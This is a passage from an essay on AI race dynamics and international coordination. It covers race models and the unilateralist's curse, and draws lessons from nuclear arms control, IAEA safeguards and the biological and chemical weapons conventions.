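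When rivals then learn about each other, those that discover a wide gap can race less hard, because the one behind is unlikely to win. Those that discover they are level cut their precautions sharply. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end.

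This complicates the case for inspections, because an inspector who reveals late in the race that two developers are level could make both speed up. But the model contains no agreements. Each state chooses once and cannot make its restraint depend on the other's, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information plays a different role when it can. Fudenberg and Koh consider that second case and find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. An inspector might help sustain restraint without speeding up the race by confirming that a developer has run the required tests but not disclosing how capable its AI system is.

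The historical support is mixed. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built faster instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that honest disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But their model is about inventing a dangerous technology, which they distinguish from building more of an existing weapon. Missile counts measure the second, and they don't show that anybody took fewer precautions.

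The atomic bomb fits better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results about fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States spent heavily on the project and tested a bomb in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

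Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This makes the model more like AI development, where a company in second place also trains and tests dangerous systems. Each team's precautions still slow it down as much as before, but the team now gets only part of their benefit. With two teams, an enmity of 1, and neither team knowing its own or its rival's capability, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75% if the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally.

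In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a lagging team that is weak or only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain that could keep the laggard from trying to catch up. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides prefer to keep the bargain even without enforcement.

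Askell and colleagues say that five factors make cooperation easier, and two of them correspond to quantities in these models. When enmity is high, a company loses more by being careful alone, and when decisiveness is high, it gains more by cheating. They add that companies nearly tied for the lead will find it harder to cooperate, and that one company's mistaken view of the risks can reduce trust among all of them. If the others expect it to rush ahead because it sees no danger, they have less reason to hold back.

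### The most mistaken developer decides

Misjudging the risks can do harm even without rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who want only the common good, each of whom can take an action that affects all the others. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best.

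Suppose several developers each have a model that would be dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as safe and releasing it. With one developer, the chance of a dangerous release is 10%. With five, the chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one dangerous release is 41%. With ten, it is 65%. The risk rises even if every developer is equally careful, because each additional developer is another chance for a mistaken release.

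These figures hold only if the developers make errors independently. If all ten rely on the same test, so that they all make the same error or none does, the chance of a release stays at 10%. If they share one judgement half the time and judge separately the other half, the chance is about 38%. Frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers and run similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated.

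Overlap also makes consultation less useful. If five developers each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, and the model is released only when at least three of them think it is safe, it gets out less than 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all make the same mistake. An agreement to decide jointly is therefore most useful when the parties test in different ways.

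A group that decides jointly can block things it should allow. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a safe and useful model as dangerous, a rule requiring unanimity blocks it 41% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle of conformity. Scientists who publish unpopular results and officials who leak evidence of crimes are both unilateralists. But the case for conformity is much better for public releases of model weights, which nobody can recall, than for dissent in general, since other people can usually correct a bad scientific paper.

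A larger number of developers makes both a dangerous release and a safety breakthrough more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that if one state solves the alignment problem and shares the solution, other states are likely to adopt it. If five independent projects each had a 10% chance of finding a solution, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would succeed. This does not cancel out the added risk, because a safety method found after a dangerous release does not undo the release.

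### Many rulebooks

Fragmented rules are a different problem from fragmented development. One company could answer to fifty regulators, and fifty companies could answer to one.

When rules differ, companies can move their business to wherever the rules are lightest (regulatory arbitrage). Shipowners have done this for decades by registering their ships in Panama or Liberia. AI companies could do the same, though Askell and colleagues cite research which found that competition between regulators can raise standards. One reason is that a large market can regulate what is sold there regardless of where the seller is based, as the European Union's AI Act does for AI models. A company can avoid the Act only by giving up European customers, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. This protects European customers fairly well, but it does much less about dangers that arise while a company is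 training a model or using it internally, because the company has not yet sold anything.

States have an equivalent practice called forum shopping, in which they take an issue to the international body most likely to give them the answer they want. In the 1980s the United States was unhappy with progress at the World Intellectual Property Organization, so it pressed for patents and copyright to be included in the world trade talks, where it had more leverage. Those talks produced the TRIPS agreement in 1994. A state that dislikes one body's proposals on AI can turn to another body, or cite the second process as a reason to delay the first.

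Duplicated standards are mostly a nuisance, but they can leave gaps. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore meets the EU threshold but not California's. If the developer's next model is large enough to meet both, the developer may have to write two sets of reports, and the staff who write the second set could have spent that time on testing.

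Governance with many centres also has advantages. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career defending polycentric systems, in which many authorities of different sizes make rules somewhat independently. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police forces and found that small departments often served residents better than large ones. She later argued that cities, regions and companies should not wait for a global treaty before cutting their carbon emissions. They could try different methods and copy what worked, and people build trust more easily when they can watch one another.

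Her argument applies only partly to AI, because one reckless frontier developer can undo the restraint of all the others, while one polluting city cannot. Variety is more useful for problems that stay local, such as bias in hiring software, and for learning which kinds of tests work.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared centralised and fragmented governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argued that a single international body would have more authority, make forum shopping harder, and help poor countries, which cannot send diplomats to a dozen separate processes. But it would be slow, and if it failed there would be nothing else in place. It would also have to choose between strict terms that few states accept and weak terms that many do. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but that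 getting stuck with a badly designed one could be worse. That seems right, and it suggests centralising as little as possible, perhaps only the rules for the few training runs that could endanger everyone.

### The developers just behind

Even a perfect agreement among the leaders would last only until others caught up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. The estimates used different measures, so they don't prove that the gap shrank by three quarters, and both predate the 2026 models. But Axios has reported fears this year that Chinese open-weight models are still gaining.

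If the leaders pause for a year while the followers continue at their old pace, followers who start a year behind will catch up just as the pause ends. Followers who start three months behind will catch up after three months and be nine months ahead by the end, so the leaders would have little reason to keep the agreement after the first three months.

This probably exaggerates how fast the followers would arrive. Some of them learn from the leaders' published methods or train on the leaders' models' answers, so they would slow down too if the leaders stopped. Benchmarks may also overstate the followers' abilities, and they don't cover models that leading companies have built but not released. Even so, a pact among three or four American companies seems more likely to gain some months for safety work than to stop frontier progress. A longer pause would have to include the main open-weight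 developers or limit the chips they can use.

An agreement that covers open-weight models would also take away some of their benefits. Outside researchers can study these models in ways that they can't study closed ones, and people in countries without a frontier developer can run them without asking an American company for permission.

### Is there really a race?

Some critics think talk of a race is a large part of the danger. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, largely agree. They see no sign yet of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and China does not obviously behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.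 The United States has loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is odd if it believes the winner will rule the world. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the story of an AI race does harm by changing what each side expects of the other. In a stag hunt, being careful is worthwhile only if you are confident the other side will be careful too, and every speech about its determination to win lowers that confidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that hype can lead a state to believe wrongly that small leads will decide everything, and so to take risks that gain it nothing. In 2023, they could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. According to Rendall and colleagues, many now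 expect it within ten years, which makes the urgency harder to dismiss as hype. But even if human-level AI arrives soon, a three-month lead may not be decisive.

A race that began as a story can still become real. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Chinese planners can't safely assume that this is only talk. China's public restraint is fairly weak evidence that it isn't racing, since a state racing in secret would show much the same restraint in public. The contest among American companies would continue even if China had no AI industry.

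Others object that competition can make products safer, since customers and courts can punish careless AI companies as they punish careless drug companies. Askell and colleagues add that being first may not be much of an advantage, because a company that enters the market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Both points hold for ordinary products, but the first depends on customers being able to judge safety, and a hospital buying a complex AI system often can't. It also leaves out people who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes.

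Lawsuits are a poor deterrent to the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 million faces a 1% chance of doing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If it cares only about money, it will spend up to $1 million to prevent something that the public would pay $100 million to prevent. Competition probably rewards a company whose coding assistant doesn't delete users' files, but it gives the company much less reason to guard against a rare catastrophe.

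Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer. If the United States had a healthy lead, it could use part of it for alignment when AI development became dangerous. The race model partly supports him. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so doubling A's lead from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles its safety. But the model treats the lead as given and leaves out both the effort of gaining one and the rival's effort to prevent it. If both sides increase their efforts, the gap may not grow. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the American government would use the lead for safety, or that China would do nothing while it fell behind.

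They name three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The first is that the United States might lose. On its own, this is a weak reason not to race, because a country that holds back while its rival races is even more likely to lose. It supports holding back only if both sides do.

The second danger is war. A race could rush states into letting AI make military decisions, and make it hard to tell which of them is stronger. A government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres, although Rendall and colleagues admit that this is hard to imagine between two nuclear powers unless the danger was obvious.

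Rendall and colleagues consider only the third risk, losing control of the AI itself, to be new, and they think it could be far worse than the others. Rivals' interests also overlap most on this risk, since no state gains if another state's AI escapes control. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think states should likewise share alignment research, even without a treaty.

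The race model gives some idea of how much shared research could reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose such research halves the speed a team loses for any given level of safety, which has the same effect as doubling *µ*. If two teams keep racing and their enmity stays at 1, the risk falls from 67% to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and from 67% to 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

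## Nuclear weapons: a failed plan and a partial treaty system

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under certain conditions. The talks failed within a year. Governments later built a weaker system of treaties and inspections, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

### The offer of 1946

The American proposal began with five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee they advised, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If a state could run its own uranium plants and only had to promise not to make bombs, an inspector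 who found a plant would still have to guess its owner's intentions. Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with only police powers offered "little hope".

The consultants proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant and do all the research on atomic explosives. States could do other research and run the safer reactors under licence. Anyone else who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have a warning and plants of their own. Part of the scheme relied on "denatured" nuclear fuel that could not be made into a bomb. People believed at the time that this was technically possible, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of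 Powerful Technology* that it is not.

The United States would lose its monopoly in steps over several years, and the consultants left the order of those steps to negotiation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that bomb-making facilities would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and changed it. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for swift punishment of violators, which the five permanent members of the Security Council must not be able to veto. He wanted no delay because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. He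 also set a condition that the consultants had left open, that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system of control, including penalties, was working. Meanwhile, one of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed roughly the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

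On 30 December the Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and by early 1947 it had failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Why the talks failed

Each plan required the other side to make an irreversible concession first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal where its uranium was while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone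 could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building any.

Rivals of equal strength can often avoid this problem by disarming in small steps. If each has ten bombs, they can scrap one each at a time, and neither risks being more than one behind. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bombs, so the two sides could not trade reductions this way. Zaidi and Dafoe include equal military power among the circumstances that might have made a deal possible.

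The second difficulty was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. Stalin had reason to fear this, because several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and even Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war.

The negotiators argued most about the veto, although it was probably the least important issue. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war over it, whatever the voting rules were. The Soviets had a better reason to care about the veto. Most UN members sided with the United States, so the Soviets expected it to control any majority vote on punishment.

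Distrust was growing too. In early 1946 a Soviet spy ring came to light in the West, and the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran. This much distrust could ruin an agreement even in a stag hunt, where each side wants to hold back if the other will. But both governments seem to have wanted the bomb even if the other side held back. From August 1945, Stalin was committed to building one. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. American officials wanted bombs to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many of them thought they would win a nuclear arms race. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

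If so, the game was a prisoner's dilemma or something worse, and better stages or more trust would not have been enough. This makes the bomb programmes already under way the best single explanation. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They also warn that it is a single case, with much thinner evidence from the Soviet side. Nobody made Stalin a fairer offer, so Gromyko's recollection does not prove how he would have responded to one.

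The American misjudgement of how long the nuclear monopoly would last may be the more useful part of the story. The United States had the most to offer while it had the monopoly, but the monopoly also made its officials feel they did not need a deal. If they had known it would last only three more years, they might have valued an agreement more.

### Smaller agreements that lasted

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his last one read out on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, the hotline. It limited no weapons and needed no inspectors. Neither side could gain much by breaking the agreement, because each wanted the other to understand it in a crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 the Americans used the line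 to explain what their fleet was doing. (The AI incident channel between the United States and China has a similar purpose.)

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Other countries can detect a test in the open air without visits because its fallout drifts across borders. The treaty did a lot for public health but little to slow the arms race. The two superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

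The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. It inspects the dangerous plants but leaves them under national control, which is fairly close to the arrangement that Acheson's committee had dismissed.

Most IAEA inspections now rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a bargain between two groups of states. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA checks, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Any member can leave on three months' notice. Nearly every state has joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

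The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed partly because it required much less of the most powerful states. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. Neither superpower had to scrap any warheads to join. Most of the states that gave something up had no nuclear weapons, and many of them, such as West Germany and Japan, were under American protection.

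### How safeguards work

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, begin with a declaration in which a state lists all its nuclear material and describes the plants that handle it. Each plant then keeps accounts of its material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If a physical count finds 88 kg, the missing 2 kg is "material unaccounted for". Somebody may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

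Inspectors then visit to compare the accounts with what is there. They count and weigh items, take samples for laboratory analysis, and leave cameras and tamper-evident seals to monitor the material between visits.

The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs. Some critics think these quantities are too high, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it is low-enriched uranium.

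In June 2025, for example, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, at about 42 kg per bomb (25 kg of uranium-235). The estimate was precise, but it didn't determine how anyone should respond. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants that month, and the inspectors lost track of the uranium.

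Accounting for nuclear material works less well in large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, even if nobody had stolen any. Cameras and seals can reveal some thefts that the accounting would miss.

If nuclear material accounting or inspections suggest cheating, the IAEA's board can report the state to the Security Council. The agency cannot punish states, and any permanent member of the Council can still veto punishment, a power Baruch wanted to remove.

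### What the treaty prevented and what it missed

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The treaty is only part of the reason. Bombs are expensive, American allies had less need of their own, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon their programmes. Many states probably signed because they had already decided against the bomb. But safeguards gave each of them some evidence that its neighbours were holding back too, which players in a stag hunt need in order to cooperate.

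South Africa built six bombs in secret, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the treaty in 1991. It is still the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Inspectors compared years of production records with the uranium that remained and found no sign of a hidden stock. The checks worked partly because the government wanted them to. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white government was preparing to hand over power.

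Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Iraq was secretly working on enrichment in other buildings at the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Inspectors with much wider powers uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which allows inspectors to visit undeclared places and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material, but only in states that choose to sign it.

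Verification worked in North Korea, as it had not in Iraq, but enforcement failed. In 1992 the government declared about 90 grams of plutonium from a single batch, but inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. More than ten years of threats and bargaining followed, including a deal with the United States that froze the main reactor for eight years. North Korea announced its exit from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until that year.

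The five recognised nuclear powers have only partly kept their side of the bargain. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now. The biggest cuts came after the United States and the Soviet Union had reached rough equality and could match each other's reductions. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, the declaration helped prepare the way for a 1987 treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles and a 1991 treaty cutting long-range weapons. Both treaties included extensive on-site inspections.

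New START, the last of these agreements between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia stopped taking part in its inspections and data exchanges in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads and China has more than 600, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Nuclear testing may also resume. According to Gulf News' *Trump hails lowered 10% tariff, rare earth deal with Xi*, in October 2025 President Trump ordered weapons tests to begin but did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions, which the United States last carried out in 1992.

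In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev declaration. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. China says the other two must make deep cuts before it accepts any limits, so the stronger and weaker powers disagree about who should go first, as they did in 1946.

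### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear history to AI and found that many of them do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some draw lessons from failures, and some cite the Acheson-Lilienthal report to show that governments have taken drastic proposals seriously. This is a fair defence of using the comparison as a source of ideas, but anyone who wants to copy a nuclear institution still has to know which features of the two technologies match.

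The politics of AI are fairly similar to those of nuclear weapons. A few states lead, each thinks its security may depend on staying ahead, and the technology has both civilian and military uses. Inspection poses a similar difficulty, because an inspector who learns enough about a data centre to confirm what it is training may also learn how to copy the model or where to attack. The order of events in Baruch's plan would also be a problem for AI. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a rival will not accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China would probably see an American offer to freeze AI at today's level in much the same way.

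Secrecy was a poor way to protect a lead in the 1940s. Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a study that Hatz discusses, therefore argues that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build powerful systems, because rivals close behind would leave them little time for it. Sharing safety methods also has limits. Jeffrey Ding, in another work Hatz reviews, found that more complex nuclear safety technologies took more trust to share, because explaining them exposed sensitive information. Alignment techniques that depend on the details of a particular model could be hard to share for the same reason.

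One large difference is that the American government owned the bombs Baruch offered to give up in 1946, whereas companies own today's frontier models. Zaidi and Dafoe expect these companies to push the science forward whatever governments do. That probably overstates the companies' independence, since a government can license them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty already relies on states to control the private firms that run reactors. But those firms make money by selling electricity and don't need bombs to do so, while AI companies earn their money from the systems that an agreement would limit.

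Software is also much harder to account for than plutonium. Stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory, but someone can steal a model's weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and inspectors can count them. In one of the more optimistic works in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but they concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

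A limit on chips would also go out of date. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA has been able to keep the same 8 kg threshold for decades. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a system that needs 1,000 chips today would need 125 in two years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold and end up counting chips in ordinary businesses. For reasons like these, most of the works Hatz reviews on an "IAEA for AI" advise against simply copying the agency.

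Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference that may matter more than any of these. Once a country can be sure of destroying its enemy even after a surprise attack, extra warheads add little. Neither superpower lost much by stopping, which helped them eventually agree on limits. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, so a country that agreed to stop would give up more.

They also note that the dangers of AI are harder to picture, whereas everyone in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Even so, the Baruch talks, which began ten months after the bombing, failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing, when five states already had nuclear weapons. A first AI disaster therefore might not be enough to make governments cooperate.

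## Biological and chemical weapons: bans without and with inspection

Chemical and biological weapons come from the same science as dyes, medicines and vaccines, so a ban has to leave most of that science alone. Diplomats discussed them together until 1968, when Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. This led to a biological weapons treaty in 1972 with no inspectors, and a chemical weapons treaty in 1993 whose inspectors visit private factories.

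### The ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because it doesn't list specific germs, it covers even those that nobody could have engineered in 1972, when it opened for signature. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb. A breach therefore depends on intent, which is hard to determine by looking at a laboratory's equipment.

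The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and the United States did not think inspections were worth insisting on. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Inspection also looked nearly hopeless, since a small sample of bacteria can be grown into a military stock within weeks, using equipment that also makes vaccines.

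A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. No member used this procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then broke it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organisation, to develop weapons alongside the army's laboratories. By some estimates the whole programme employed as many as 60,000 people at its height. Ken Alibek, who ran a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan, said the plant could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

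In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American and Russian team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

Satellite photographs of Biopreparat's buildings could not show what went on inside. Western governments learned that mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, although their hosts denied having a weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke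 down before outsiders got into its military laboratories. The American government says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

According to Alibek, he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but the treaty gave them no way to find out. The belief may have been partly an excuse, since it also justified their budgets.

### Adding inspectors later

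In the 1990s, members of the biological weapons treaty negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. Governments would have declared their biodefence laboratories and some vaccine plants, and inspectors would have visited a random selection of them and investigated suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats.

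Both could be true, because a cheat can sterilise its tanks before the inspectors arrive, while an honest vaccine maker has years of expensive research that they can see. American drug companies had lobbied against random visits, and Russian experts' visits to Pfizer under the exchange with Moscow had not reassured them. But industry was only part of the reason for the American rejection. The US government had secret biodefence projects, including one to build a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Critics also pointed out that American negotiators had helped weaken the protocol before the US government called it too weak. Several other governments disliked parts of it, and the talks stopped after the US rejected it.

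Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. By the end of its ninth session, in August 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But no part of the text binds anyone until every member accepts the whole, and the draft would set up another group to discuss verification. Negotiators still disagree about whether that group could consider legally binding measures, a phrase the United States has questioned. Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions.

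A dispute over exports is another obstacle, alongside verification. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse it, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027. Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", CBW Events reports.

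### Inspectors in private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bases its ban on purpose, so any poison counts as a chemical weapon if someone intends to use it as one. It adds lists of chemicals to watch, and it created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check them. The treaty took effect in 1997, and only four states remain outside it.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. They must also declare factories that handle listed chemicals. Sarin, a nerve agent, is on the strictest list because it has almost no civilian use. A member may hold no more than one tonne of the chemicals on that list, for purposes such as testing gas masks. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in inks and dyes, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one step, so plants that handle more than modest amounts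 face inspection. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but it is now a raw material for plastics, so only plants that make a lot of it have to report.

In a routine inspection, a team arrives after a few days' notice and compares a plant's records and equipment with its declaration. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and 241 for 2027, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). If it chose at random among the roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection, 241 visits a year would give each site about a 5% chance of a visit in any year and a 39% chance of at least one over ten years. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cheating gains one point, so a 5% chance of detection would deter it only if the penalty exceeded 20 points.

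In practice the OPCW visits the riskiest plants much more often. But it planned to take samples on only six missions in 2025, and its routine inspections cover only plants that governments have declared.

Challenge inspections are meant to fill that gap. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. No government is known to have demanded a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. A government that did so might have to reveal secret intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand in return. The United States also weakened the rule for itself with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

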